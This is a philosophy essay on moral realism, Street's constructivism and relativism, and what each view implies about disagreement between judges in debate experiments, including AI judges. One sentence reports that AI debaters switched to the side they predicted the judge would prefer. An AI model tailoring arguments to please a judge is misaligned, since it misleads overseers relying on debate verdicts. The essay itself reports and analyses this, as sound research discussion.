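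Wright doubts that morality has cognitive command. He accepts that moral disagreements often come from confusion, ignorance or prejudice. But realists need to show that they must always come from such failings, and he thinks anyone who has studied disputes over mercy killing, sexual morality or the status of animals will find that hard to believe. If he is right, Ben and Chloe may disagree without any cognitive failing that an experimenter could find. Wright adds that Chloe could still criticise Ben for a *moral* shortcoming, perhaps that he cares too little about hungry strangers. However, only someone who already takes a moral position can see such a shortcoming, so a neutral auditor of the debate could not report it.

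Wright also gives a second reason for doubt, which helps explain why moral debates have no answer key. When a pond freezes, people come to believe that it has frozen, but the goldfish also gather near the bottom, someone slips, and a thermometer on the surface reads zero. Wright finds it hard to think of anything that a fact about obligation explains except through people recognizing that fact. If two judges disagreed about the pond, we could check the thermometer, but if they disagreed about Ana's obligation, we could only consult more judges.

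### Realists who expect agreement and realists who don't

Many philosophers have thought that realists are committed to some kind of eventual agreement. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, calls this idea the "Convergence Thesis", the claim that moral realism is false if there are fundamental moral disagreements. A disagreement is fundamental if it would persist among people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. Hassan cites some of realism's defenders among the philosophers who accept the thesis. They usually deny that the disagreements we see are fundamental.

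Boyd and David Brink both defend realism in this way. Boyd stresses disagreement over non-moral facts, as when two people differ about the death penalty because they differ about its effects. His definition of realism also includes the claim that people can find out the moral facts. Brink puts more weight on a lack of systematic reflection. He argues that disagreement is unsurprising because many people have never tested their moral beliefs against one another or tried to fit them into a coherent whole. Derek Parfit adds that secular moral philosophy is young, and that it is too early to give up hope of the kind of agreement science has achieved. Michael Smith is more optimistic. He argues that since people have come to agree on some moral questions, such as slavery, rational and fully informed people would probably resolve today's disagreements too.

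If Boyd and Brink are right that ignorance and lack of reflection cause most moral disagreement, judges should disagree less after a good debate than before it. A good debater has an incentive to correct a false statistic, expose a bias, and show that a principle has consequences the judge wouldn't accept. If judges disagree just as much afterward, either the debate failed to supply the missing information and reflection, or Boyd and Brink are wrong about the causes. According to Enoch, Brink later came to think that there was no good reason to believe either that irresolvable moral disagreement is possible or that it isn't.

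Other realists reject the demand for convergence altogether. In *Moral Realism without Convergence* (2010), Sarah McGrath argues that realists are committed only to trivial convergence claims. One such claim would be that people who know all the moral truths agree about morality. This is true if realism is true, but it gives no reason to expect two judges who have read the same transcript to agree.

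Enoch argues for a similar conclusion with an example from arithmetic. Joan and John, who are both intelligent, sober and careful, each work through the same long calculation and get different answers. We infer that at least one of them slipped, even before we find the slip, because we already believe that such sums have one correct answer. Enoch thinks that a moral realist can likewise treat two people's disagreement over whether to criminalise a drug as evidence that one of them has made a cognitive error, without knowing what the error was.

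He also denies that any method is guaranteed to end moral disagreement. People may reject a sound argument because they aren't clever enough to follow it, have strange views about evidence, refuse to listen, or stand to lose by accepting it, but its conclusion is still true.

This seems right as a defence of realism, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to rely on debate verdicts. Enoch can allow unlimited disagreement because he allows any number of moral mistakes, but in a debate each mistake counts against the protocol or its judges. Joan and John can also compare their working line by line and will usually find the slip, whereas Ben and Chloe's argument about a promise may contain no step that anyone can check in this way.

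Realists don't like the idea of moral facts that nobody can discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the realist Russ Shafer-Landau as saying that such a position would have "about zero appeal". But it also describes a middle position, on which people can discover some moral facts in favourable circumstances. If that is right, debate could be reliable on some moral questions and unreliable on others. A single accuracy figure for "moral questions" could then be misleading, and experimenters would do better to report disagreement separately for each type of question.

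### Trying the usual excuses on Ben and Chloe

The most common explanation of a moral disagreement is that the two sides disagree about something non-moral. Ben and Chloe agree about what the money would do, but they might still differ about whether the dead friend would have released Ana from her promise if he had known about the famine, or whether dying people would stop trusting such promises if she broke this one. Enoch mentions that different cultures may treat corpses differently because they have different beliefs about what happens after death, and not because they have different basic values. Similarly, if Ben thinks that the friend still exists and will be hurt, and Chloe thinks that he is gone, they may hold the same principle about promises. An experimenter could ask them about these beliefs, or add a sentence to the question telling both judges what to assume.

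Enoch doubts that clearing up the facts would end all moral disagreement. He finds it hard to believe that a Nazi would come to support human rights after some lessons in the physiology of pain. Ben and Chloe's much milder disagreement could also survive agreement on the facts. Ben can accept every fact Chloe mentions and still think a promise to a dying man comes first.

Bias is a more plausible explanation than it first appears. Enoch's main example is also famine relief. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that most people in rich countries ought to give away almost everything they have. Anyone who accepted this would have to either give up most of their belongings or admit to being a terrible person, so Enoch finds it unsurprising that nearly everybody rejects the argument, whether or not it is sound. Ben may sense that if famine relief outweighs a deathbed promise, it also outweighs his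 holiday. An AI judge has no savings to protect, but it could have learned the same bias from text written by people who do. One could test for this bias by changing who pays. If Ben puts the promise first when the money comes from people like him, but famine relief first when it comes from a distant government, then his verdicts don't come from his principle about promises.

Vagueness doesn't help much in this case, because Ana did promise. It might have helped if she had only said "I'll see what I can do", since it would then be unclear whether she had promised anything. Enoch also raises a general problem with using vagueness to excuse both sides. If it is indeterminate what Ana ought to do, then Ben is wrong to say that she ought to build the memorial and Chloe is wrong to say that she ought to give the money away, so there are two mistakes to explain instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia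 of Philosophy adds that competent people would probably notice the indeterminacy and hold back from a confident view.

A judge can decline to pick a winner only if the rules allow it. When a protocol requires a winner, two judges who think the question has no determinate answer may still appear to disagree, because each had to pick something. Adding "neither answer is correct" as an option solves this. If Ben and Chloe both choose it, their original disagreement was due to the answer format.

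The last excuse is that keeping a promise and saving lives are values with no common scale. The memorial might then be neither better nor worse than famine relief, nor exactly as good. One sign of this is that a judge still can't rank the options after ten pounds is added to the relief fund, which would make famine relief the better choice if the two had been exactly equal in value. Ana may then do either. Ben and Chloe would both be mistaken if they said that she *must* do what they chose, but not if they only said which option they would pick. So a realist who takes this excuse seriously should ask judges what Ana may do as well as what she ought to do, and let them answer that both options are permissible.

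### Disagreement that might survive all of this

The best-known attempt to find a real example is by John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008). Sneddon (2009) summarises the familiar argument behind it. Scientists from very different cultures can typically agree in assessing an explanation, and this agreement is one of the marks of success that make scientific realism plausible. Ethics seems to lack such agreement, so moral realism doesn't get the same support. Realists can reply that the moral disagreements are superficial, and Doris and Plakias wanted evidence that at least one of them isn't.

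They used research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on why certain kinds of violence are more common among white, non-Hispanic people in the American South than in the North. Cohen and Nisbett attributed the difference to a "culture of honour", in which a harsh response to even a small insult is acceptable, and traced that culture to settlers whose ancestors had herded animals in places like Scotland. A herder known to retaliate was less likely to have his cattle stolen.

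Doris and Plakias argue that none of the usual ways of explaining away the disagreement fits well. Southerners and northerners don't seem to differ about the non-moral facts of an insult, such as what was said or how badly the other man was hurt, and there is no obvious bias on one side only. They tentatively conclude that the disagreement might persist even in ideal conditions. The conclusion should stay tentative, because the evidence shows that the two groups differ, but not what either would think after careful reflection. A southerner who noticed that the rule about insults began as a way to protect cattle might decide that it no longer made sense for people who don't keep any.

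Moral disagreement may therefore still be due to a lack of systematic reflection, as Brink proposes. But it is hard to tell when somebody has reflected enough. Philosophers disagree about how to describe the right method of reflection, whether to use it at all, and whether the influence of emotion counts as a distortion. Without an agreed list of shortcomings, nobody can say with much confidence how much moral disagreement would remain if people overcame them.

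A debate experiment could improve on this evidence. Researchers could give judges from both groups the same case of an insult and a shove, ask for a verdict, show them a strong debate, and ask again. A smaller gap after the debate would give some support to Brink, though the researchers would have to check that the judges were responding to the arguments and not just conforming. If the gap stayed the same size, a realist could still say that the debate hadn't given people enough reflection. But much of the purpose of debate is to provide the reflection that people can't manage alone, so a realist who defends the view this way concedes that the protocol didn't work.

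### What to count against the protocol

Order-sensitivity is the easiest case for a realist. The promise and the famine are the same whichever argument Ben reads first, so if he picks the memorial in one order and famine relief in the other, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. The accuracy ceiling applies here too. If reversing the order changes a judge's verdict on 20% of questions, the judge's average accuracy over the two orders is at most 90%. If the order affects most judges, the protocol is at fault. If it affects only Ben, replacing him is simpler than changing the protocol.

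Even when one of Ben's two verdicts is correct, relying on it is a problem. Some philosophers hold that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it is "safe", meaning that the person couldn't easily have reached a false belief by the same method. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is hard to say in general what counts as the same method, or as "easily". Both are fairly clear in a debate. The method is the protocol with this particular judge, and the order may depend on a coin toss. If Ben would have given the opposite verdict had the coin landed the other way, his verdict isn't safe, even if it is true.

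Disagreement between judges is harder to diagnose. Suppose the dying friend left a letter releasing Ana from her promise. If one debater quotes the letter and Ben overlooks it, the mistake is his. If both debaters have the letter and neither mentions it, the protocol has failed, because competition should have led one of them to mention it. If the question left unclear whether there was a letter, and Ben assumed there wasn't while Chloe assumed there was, the experimenter should rewrite the question before blaming anyone. The same applies to questions where the values are incomparable and the rules force a choice.

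Suppose there is no letter. Ben and Chloe have understood every argument, neither has anything to gain, both could have said that either choice is permissible, and they still disagree. If the first two premises hold, a realist must say that one of them is wrong, and the disagreement lowers the accuracy ceiling like any other. But the realist can't say which one is wrong, or point to anything in the transcript that a better protocol would change. If the two judges are equally accurate, their errors are independent and one of the two answers is correct, then each answer is equally likely to be right, however good the judges are. Philosophers called conciliationists, who think equals who disagree should become less confident, would give Ben and Chloe that advice. It is sensible on realist assumptions, but it assumes that both are trying to report the same fact.

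## On Street's Humean constructivism, when can two judges who disagree both be right?

Two judges who disagree can both be right when each is talking about their own reasons. On Street's theory, a person's own values determine whether a claim about that person's reasons is true, whoever makes the claim. Ben and Chloe could therefore both be right if each is saying what they themselves should do in Ana's place. If they disagree about what Ana has most reason to do, at least one of them is wrong.

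### What makes a claim about reasons true

Street holds that things are valuable because people value them, while realists hold the reverse. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) describes Street's theory as a procedure. Its inputs are everything the agent values, together with all the non-normative facts (facts about how things are, as opposed to what anyone should do), and its outputs are the agent's reasons. Street takes reasons to be the basic notion in ethics, so "Ana ought to build the memorial" means roughly that Ana has conclusive reason to build it.

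In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), Street imagines two simple organisms with one value each. One values its own survival and the other values its own death. If the first comes across a poisonous plant, it has a reason not to eat it, even if it doesn't know about the poison. The second has a reason to eat the same plant. Neither is mistaken in its basic value, because neither has another value to test it against and there is no standard outside their values. But the first organism still makes a mistake if it eats the plant.

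Nobody has to carry out the procedure for the result to hold. Ana has her reasons whether or not she ever works them out.

### What "follows from" means

A 2013 seminar handout, *Applications in Metaethics*, reconstructs Street's reasoning in four steps. For example, a woman might judge that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, when the only way to do so is by plane.

1. If she knows this and has both points clearly in mind, she can't also judge that she has no reason at all to board a plane. Street thinks that someone who said so wouldn't really be making the judgment about Rome, much as a person with no children isn't a parent.
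2. If she doesn't know that a plane is the only way, then by her own lights she still has a reason to board one.
3. The judgment that she has this reason therefore withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments.
4. If constructivism is true, she has a reason to board a plane.

Street calls the rule in the first step "constitutive" because it is part of what judging is. Another such rule is that nobody can, with full awareness, take a fact both to be a reason for doing something and not to be one. Sankaran's *Two Essays on Constructivism* (2014) gives a simple example of a reason someone doesn't know she has. A thirsty person who has reason to drink water has reason to drink H2O, even if she has never heard of the formula and would deny having that reason.

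These rules don't cover conflicts between values. In an example from the handout, Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. Applying the Rome reasoning to both judgments would give her conclusive reason to eat the chili and conclusive reason not to. Street's solution is that the deeper judgment takes priority. A judgment is deeper the more strongly Beth holds it and the more central it is among her other judgments. Presumably her judgment about living a long, healthy life is deeper, so she should not eat the chili.

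*Applications in Metaethics* objects that this solution isn't part of the concept of valuing, and that weighing one judgment against another is no longer a matter of what follows from what. Greif makes a similar criticism. A smoker who cares more about his health than about the pleasure of smoking may be reasoning badly if he starts from the pleasure and concludes that he needn't worry about his health, but he still values things. Without a rule of priority, he gets one answer if he starts from pleasure and the opposite if he starts from health. Street accepts that if the answer depended on something so arbitrary, there would be no fact about what his reasons are.

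The criticism matters for Ana because her problem is a conflict of values, not a question about means. If she holds one of the two values more deeply, Street's rule gives an answer. Otherwise, she may have an unstated view about how to trade the two off. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), Street allows that some conflicts have no solution, but suspects that many apparent dilemmas come from a lack of knowledge. In a real dilemma, Ana might have to make what Street calls a radical choice, which rests on no reason.

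### How people get their own reasons wrong

Street insists that people are often wrong about their reasons. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, illustrates several kinds of mistake with Laura, who thinks she has reason to order a dish because it contains bluefin tuna. She may not know that the species is endangered. She may know this, and believe that nobody should eat endangered species, but fail to connect the two when she orders. Or she may never have wondered whether tuna could be a reason *against* ordering, because her parents always ate it. That counts as a mistake if she values being the sort of person who would wonder. Hopster works out what follows from her standpoint by asking what she would judge if she were fully coherent, imaginative and informed.

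Street gives the example of Alex, a smoker who values both the pleasure of a cigarette and his long-term health. He also has projects he wants to complete in his seventies, and they depend on his being healthy. Given those projects, he may be underestimating how important his health is to him. Debate looks well suited to exposing this kind of error, since an opposing debater has an incentive to bring up the projects.

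Greif argues that the theory leaves less room for error than this suggests. Suppose Alex hears all of it, says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking indefinitely. He may have misjudged the importance of his values, or he may have changed them, in which case he is no longer making a mistake on Street's view. Greif sees no way for Street to tell the two cases apart, and concludes that she isn't entitled to claim that people misjudge their own values. They could still be wrong because they had the facts wrong.

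Greif's conclusion seems too strong, because two situations can differ even when someone's behaviour doesn't show which one he is in. We also usually have more evidence than the smoking. If Alex is still saving money for the projects and lies to his doctor about cigarettes, he probably hasn't stopped caring about his health. But the objection does apply to a debate experiment in which Ben's verdict is the only evidence of his values. Any verdict fits some set of values, so the experimenter could never show that Ben had made this kind of mistake.

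Sankaran discusses a deeper version of the worry, that if Ben's own judgments also settle what they commit him to, then whatever he accepts is correct. Sankaran answers that the practices of a community of reasoners fix what a judgment means. Ben can decide how much promises matter to him, but he can't decide by himself what making a promise commits him to. This allows Ben to be wrong, but it relies on a standard that isn't wholly his own.

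### Whose standpoint counts

Sankaran quotes Street as holding that the standards for a person's reasons are "set by that person's set of judgments about her reasons". Greif explains that Street wanted to avoid speaker relativism, the view that the truth of a claim about Ana's reasons depends on the values of whoever is speaking. On that view, Ben and Chloe could say opposite things about Ana's reasons and both be right, whereas Street wanted them to be able to disagree.

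Suppose Ben judges that Ana has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and a plane is the only way to get there. From Ben's standpoint, she has a reason to board a plane. But as *Applications in Metaethics* points out, it doesn't follow that she has one. If nothing she values gives her a reason to go to Rome, Ben's judgment doesn't give her one.

On Street's theory, the truth of a judgment about someone's reasons depends on that person's standpoint. Hopster writes at one point that it depends on the standpoint of the person making the judgment, which fits the theory only when people are judging their own reasons. His example with two people is consistent with Street. Louis thinks that Laura has reason not to order the tuna, and whether he is right depends on her standpoint. He could be right even though she disagrees, perhaps because he knows that the species is endangered and that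 she cares about such things. A judge needs to know an agent's values but doesn't have to share them, and Hopster adds that people can often judge each other's reasons fairly well, because they may be acquainted or have similar needs and upbringings.

### The three questions about Ana's promise

If Ana's values settle what she ought to do, there is one correct answer, so Ben and Chloe can't both be right. Suppose Ana left a well-paid job to work in refugee camps, and thinks of promises mainly as a way for living people to rely on each other. Famine relief then probably follows from her standpoint, so Chloe is right. But Chloe chose famine relief because she herself puts welfare first. If Ana had built her life around loyalty to her friends, the same reasoning would have led Chloe to the wrong answer. If Ana's values leave the matter open, both judges are wrong to say that she has conclusive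 reason to do what they chose.

The original description of the case includes almost nothing about Ana's values. Two judges who read only that description would have to guess her values, and might well substitute their own. On Street's view, the answer depends on Ana's values, so the question is incomplete without them. An experimenter could describe her values to both judges, or let the debaters question her before the debate.

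The same applies to the Reddit experiments, where the models judged stories about what the narrator and other people did. If a verdict is a claim about what those people had reason to do, the models' different values don't make two conflicting verdicts both right. Wherever the people's own standpoints determine the answer, disagreement limits the models' average accuracy as much as it does under realism. But calling someone an asshole may not be a claim about their reasons at all. On Street's view, a thoroughly selfish narrator could have had conclusive reason to do something that everybody would still call rotten.

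**What ought the judge to do in Ana's place?** Ben's answer is about what Ben ought to do and Chloe's is about what Chloe ought to do, so they may both be right. They could disagree on every question of this kind without either making a mistake, so their disagreement doesn't limit how accurate they can be.

They could also both be wrong. Suppose Ben would, on reflection, spend the dead friend's savings on an urgent operation for a neighbour, and doesn't think that distance makes a life matter less. Famine relief might then follow from his own standpoint, even though he confidently voted for the memorial.

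The phrase "in Ana's place" is also ambiguous. Street takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams the idea that claims about someone's reasons are like advice that begins "If I were you…", which starts from the other person's point of view. So a judge who imagines having Ana's values as well as her problem is answering the question about Ana's reasons. To ask about the judge's own reasons, the experimenter should tell judges to keep their own values and take on only her circumstances.

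**Which policy should the hospice adopt?** On Street's theory, reasons belong to agents, and it isn't obvious that a hospice is one. If it has settled commitments, such as a founding charter that puts patients' wishes first, we might treat those as its standpoint and ask what follows from them. Ben and Chloe couldn't then both be right about opposite policies. If it has no such standpoint, the theory still applies to each committee member's vote. Ben may be right to vote for one policy and Chloe for the other, but that wouldn't settle which policy the hospice should adopt.

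Even a unanimous committee could give some volunteers bad advice. If it tells volunteers in its policy that they always have conclusive reason to keep deathbed promises, this will be true of some and false of others, depending on what they value. The committee can avoid this problem by making a rule about what the hospice will permit, which involves no claim about each volunteer's reasons.

### What counts as a failed debate

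On Street's theory, a debate fails when its verdict doesn't follow from the relevant standpoint and the facts. If the question is what Ana should do, the relevant standpoint is hers, whoever the judge is. So if two judges reach different verdicts, the debate has failed for at least one of them. But if the question is what the judge should do, the relevant standpoint is the judge's own, so two judges can reach different verdicts without either debate failing.

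A verdict that changes with the order of the arguments is harder to excuse, even when the question is about the judge's own conduct. If Ben's standpoint settles what *he* should do, and reading the arguments didn't change that standpoint, then one of his two verdicts is wrong, just as it would be under realism.

The theory also affects which arguments are fair. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models often switched to the side they predicted the judge would prefer. Arguing from the judge's values is reasonable if the question is what the judge should do, because the answer depends on those values. But if the question is what Ana should do, the answer depends on Ana's values, and appealing to the judge's can lead to the right verdict only by luck.

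### How different can two standpoints be?

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants to torture people for fun and is perfectly coherent. He knows all the relevant facts, including how much his victims suffer, and has made no error in reasoning. Street accepts that such a person is possible and that he would have conclusive reason to torture people. The example is meant to show that moral conclusions don't follow merely from valuing something. On her view, if two AI systems debated what this Caligula should do, the correct verdict would be that he should torture people. Others could still have excellent reasons to stop him, but those reasons would come from their own values.

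Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this attitude irrational even if the man's preferences were consistent. Street defends the man in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. If she is right, even the reason to avoid one's own future agony depends on caring about it.

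It matters whether the man is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains, his preferences might change at midnight, so that on Tuesday morning he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. Street points out that he would then be in conflict with himself, because his earlier self plotted to make his Tuesday self suffer. If he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday, he never regrets the choice, and it is harder to say what he did wrong.

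Street thinks that when we imagine such characters accurately, they look less like human beings than like "an interesting visitor from another planet". Hopster adds that the real Caligula, who had a reputation for killing on a whim, was probably mistaken by his own standards. This is some reassurance about actual people, but it doesn't answer the objection, because if a perfectly coherent torturer would still be wrong to torture, Street's theory is false, however rare such people are.

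### Korsgaard's answer

Christine Korsgaard denies that Caligula could be fully coherent. In *The Sources of Normativity*, she argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity, and that all their other values must be consistent with that. According to Sebo (2009), in *What is Constructivism?*, Korsgaard thinks we would value humanity if we understood what our present values commit us to, not that everybody already values it. On her view, Caligula has missed something that follows from his own standpoint.

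Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, agrees with Street that the truth about someone's reasons depends on that person's standpoint. But she thinks some moral truths follow from every standpoint, a position Guardo describes as a very strong form of intersubjectivity. She should therefore expect judges to converge on those truths as their reasoning improves, even when each is asked only about their own conduct.

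It is less clear that she should expect Ben and Chloe to converge. Ben can say that keeping the promise respects his friend's humanity, and Chloe can say the same about feeding starving people. Everyone can share a value that still settles very few moral questions. Sebo makes this point about Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir, who held that anyone who values anything must value freedom. Arguably, a person could value freedom and still lie, steal or kill.

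A debate experiment with ordinary people would have trouble deciding between Korsgaard and Street, because Street also expects a lot of agreement. She attributes the similarities in people's reasons to a shared human nature, and Hopster mentions some judgments that everyone may accept, such as that a fire is a reason to keep your hand out of it. Korsgaard and Street disagree about a coherent Caligula, but no such person is available to test. AI judges don't share our evolutionary past, but they learn from human writing, so their agreement with us wouldn't settle the question either.

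### Is this just relativism?

Greif thinks that if people's reasons depend on their standpoints, and standpoints differ, then moral truth is relative to individuals. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether torturing children for fun is wrong without at least implicitly referring to somebody's standpoint.

A constructivist can accept the label. Sankaran, who is sympathetic to Street, calls one of her basic commitments "Agent-Relativism". Street's view differs from appraiser relativism, on which the judge's standards are the ones that count, and that difference is what matters for debate. On her view, Ben can be wrong about Ana even if his verdict fits his own values perfectly. The label doesn't make her view worse, but it doesn't answer the objection about torture either.

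Greif also points out that Street treats reasons for *belief* in the same way, so judges with different standards might have reason to draw different conclusions from the same evidence. This doesn't make the facts relative. In the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4's false beliefs, the version that started with a false belief gave wrong answers whatever its standards of evidence.

Street does think that one conclusion about reasons, constructivism itself, follows from every standpoint. Guardo argues that this conflicts with Street's view about belief. Street's case for constructivism relies on comparing scientific explanations by standards such as simplicity and explanatory power. Someone who didn't accept those standards might have no reason to accept her conclusion. Guardo doesn't consider this a serious problem, since real opponents of constructivism accept them.

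### Claims that hold from many standpoints

Hopster tries to recover more of morality's apparent objectivity. He calls a moral claim *standpoint-invariant* to the extent that its truth stays the same across different evaluative standpoints. On his view, the more diverse the standpoints from which a claim follows, the more objective it is. Its truth still depends on what people value, whereas a realist's moral truth would hold whatever anyone valued.

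He thinks this fits the way ordinary people talk about morality. In research he cites by Jennifer Wright and colleagues, participants saw robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as an objective matter in 60% to 85% of cases, but abortion in the first trimester in only 15%, although most classed it as a moral issue. Such studies typically count people as objectivists about an issue if they think at least one side of a disagreement must be mistaken. Other experiments found that people become more relativist when they consider someone from a very different culture, or an alien. People's beliefs about morality may be wrong, but these results weaken the argument that Street's theory must be false because everybody treats morality as fully objective.

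Whether a claim holds from *every* standpoint depends on which standpoints we include. Hopster suggests that we shouldn't regard a fully coherent Caligula as a moral agent. This protects the claim that torture is wrong for all moral agents, but it shows little if we can exclude anyone whose values are strange enough. It is safer to specify whose standpoints we mean. Nearly everyone who might judge a debate about Ana probably has values which imply that, in her place, they shouldn't spend the money on a holiday for themselves. If Ben said that he should, he would probably be wrong about what his own values imply. There is much less reason to think that all of these people's values would favour the memorial over famine relief.

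## On relativism, whose standards make a verdict correct?

Suppose Ben and Chloe disagree about what Ana ought to do. Agent relativists apply Ana's standards, so they will usually say that at least one of the two is wrong. Appraiser relativists apply the standards of whoever is judging Ana, so they can say that Ben and Chloe are each right by their own standards. Both kinds of relativist must also decide whether the relevant standards belong to an individual or a group. Depending on that choice, a lot of moral disagreement could involve no mistake, or hardly any could.

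### The agent's standards

Gilbert Harman proposed in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) that morality arises when a group of people reach an implicit agreement about their relations with one another. According to the PhilArchive summary, he thinks that an important class of moral judgments, including judgments that somebody ought to have acted differently, makes sense only in relation to such an agreement.

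Harman (1978), in *What is Moral Relativism?*, defends relativism about agents with two assumptions:

1. A moral demand applies to someone only if they accept it, or fail to accept it only because of ignorance, bad reasoning or a mental defect such as confusion.
2. One person can be subject to a demand that another rejects without any of these failings, and there may be no deeper demand that both accept and that explains the difference.

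On relativism, people can be subject to different moral demands without sharing a deeper demand that explains the difference. This excludes cases like driving on the left in England and on the right in France, since a single rule about following local law and custom explains both.

Harman's main example comes from Richard Brandt's study of the Hopi. As Harman reads it, a typical Hopi did not accept the strong demand against causing animals needless suffering that applies to a typical middle-class American, and the difference was not due to ignorance or irrationality. Harman also thinks that some professional criminals who have no qualms about killing for gain have made no error and are not subject to the demand that forbids most people to kill.

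Many readers will reject the first assumption because they think the rule against murder applies to the criminals whether or not they accept it. Harman replies that a moral demand applies to someone only if that person has a compelling reason to comply. He thinks people have such a reason only if sound reasoning, with all the relevant facts, could lead them to decide to comply, and that depends partly on what they already want and intend. Street's case for using the agent's standpoint invites a similar objection, since she accepts that a coherent Caligula has reason to torture.

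On this view, Ben and Chloe should judge Ana by her standards. If those are her society's standards, there is a right answer about what she may do, and as Kagan points out in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, anyone who disagrees with it is mistaken. But the group version can give a different answer from Street's theory. Suppose Ana's community treats deathbed promises as sacred, and she privately thinks this is superstition. By her community's standards she ought to build the memorial, though perhaps nothing in her own standpoint supports it.

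Harman allows one exception to the rule that opposite verdicts about one agent can't both be true. A person may accept two moralities that conflict in a particular case, as Sophocles' Antigone does when she must choose between loyalty to her dead brother and obedience to the king. If Ana accepts both a code of friendship and the code of a relief organisation, Ben may be right relative to one and Chloe relative to the other.

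### The judge's standards

Under appraiser relativism, a sincere verdict can still be wrong. Harman holds that two conflicting judgments are both right only if neither rests on a factual mistake, faulty reasoning or anything else that distorts judgment. Each judgment must also be right for the person who makes it and wrong for the other, so Ben would be mistaken if he gave Chloe's verdict. It isn't enough that the case is borderline and a reasonable person could go either way.

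Harman is hard to classify. He thinks relativists should judge agents only by moralities that those agents accept. But most people aren't relativists, and he counts a non-relativist's judgment as right if it is right relative to that person's own morality. He compares this to counting a Newtonian physicist's claim about an object's mass as right if it holds in the physicist's own frame of reference. This helps explain why *A 'Parallel Arguments' Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism* can treat him as an appraiser relativist. Oddly, whether Ben and Chloe can both be right about Ana may then depend on whether they are relativists.

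### Do opposite verdicts contradict each other?

Contextualists think that Ben and Chloe have asserted different propositions. Ben means that by his standards Ana ought to build the memorial, and Chloe means that by her own standards Ana ought to give the money to famine relief. Both claims can be true, just as George can be tall for a man but not tall for a basketball player.

The usual objection is that this view implies the two sides don't really disagree. MacFarlane (2006) notes in *Relativism and Disagreement* that two people aren't disagreeing if one says "My name is John" and the other says "My name is not John". But Chloe might naturally tell Ben "No, that's wrong", which would be a strange reply if he had only described his own standards.

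Contextualists can answer that people in a conversation are talking about a standard they share or are trying to establish. MacFarlane thinks this works fairly well within a conversation, but disagreement also occurs between people who have never spoken. Two research groups can reach conflicting conclusions about the likely source of an epidemic without knowing about each other. Debate judges are often in the same position. Ben and Chloe read the transcript separately, so they have no conversation to give them a common standard.

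A relativist could also accept that the disagreement is only practical. *Foundations for Moral Relativism* gives the example of the Kikuyu and the Mbuti, two African peoples who disagree over how to treat young women, although on a relativist view they do not disagree about whether any proposition is true. Ben and Chloe likewise favour incompatible uses of the same money, which is a real conflict even if both have said something true.

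MacFarlane (2014), in *Assessment Sensitivity*, offers a way to keep a stronger kind of disagreement. On assessment relativism, both people are talking about one proposition, and its truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. He develops the idea for claims such as "licorice is tasty" and leaves open whether moral terms in general work in the same way. If they do, the rule for debates would be:

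A verdict is accurate, as assessed by a given person, if it is true by that person's standards.

Ben and Chloe each reach a verdict that is accurate by their own standards and inaccurate by the other's. Nobody applying a single set of standards, including an auditor brought in to settle the matter, can count both verdicts as accurate.

Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, describes an intermediate view called non-indexical contextualism. On this view, Ben and Chloe dispute a single proposition, but each verdict is correct or incorrect by the standards of the judge who gave it, so both speak truly. Wright thinks this comes close to the everyday idea of "your truth" and "my truth", though MacFarlane denies that it is properly relativist.

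These views differ in practice when a judge's values change. Suppose Chloe later comes to put promises first. On non-indexical contextualism, her old verdict remains accurate because it fit the standards she had when she gave it, whereas on assessment relativism she should now withdraw it. A developer who used her verdicts to train a model would have to decide whether the old ones are now errors.

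MacFarlane does treat "ought" as depending on the assessor, but on the assessor's information rather than values. In one of his examples, flood waters are approaching and ten miners are all in one of two shafts. A rescuer can block only one shaft and doesn't know which one the miners are in. If he blocks the right one, everyone is saved. If he blocks the wrong one, all ten die, and if he blocks neither, one dies. Given what the rescuer knows, he ought to block neither. Someone who knows where the miners are can truly say that he ought to block the shaft they are in. Ben and Chloe read the same transcript, so a difference in information is unlikely to explain their disagreement. But MacFarlane's view would allow an auditor who later found a letter from Ana's friend to reject a verdict that was reasonable when Ben gave it.

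### Faultless disagreement

In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Most of his examples are about taste, such as whether Matisse was better than Picasso, but he lists moral value as another candidate.

A short argument seems to show that no disagreement can be faultless:

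1. Ben believes that Ana ought to build the memorial, and Chloe believes that this is not so.
2. If Ana ought to build it, Chloe believes something untrue. If not, Ben does.
3. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
4. So Ben or Chloe has made a mistake.

Kölbel revises the third step. On his version, it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true from one's own perspective, so Ben and Chloe may both be blameless. But he doesn't think every disagreement about taste is faultless. If Bob thinks one actress is prettier than another only because he has forgotten what the other looked like, he has made a mistake that a photograph could correct. And on some subjects, such as how many chairs are in a room, no difference in perspective excuses anyone.

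MacFarlane recommends avoiding the phrase "faultless disagreement" because "faultless" has several meanings. Two people can both have good evidence for opposite beliefs about the age of the earth, and in that sense even a realist accepts faultless disagreement. On assessment relativism, Ben and Chloe can each follow the rules for making assertions, but neither can coherently call the other's verdict true while keeping their own.

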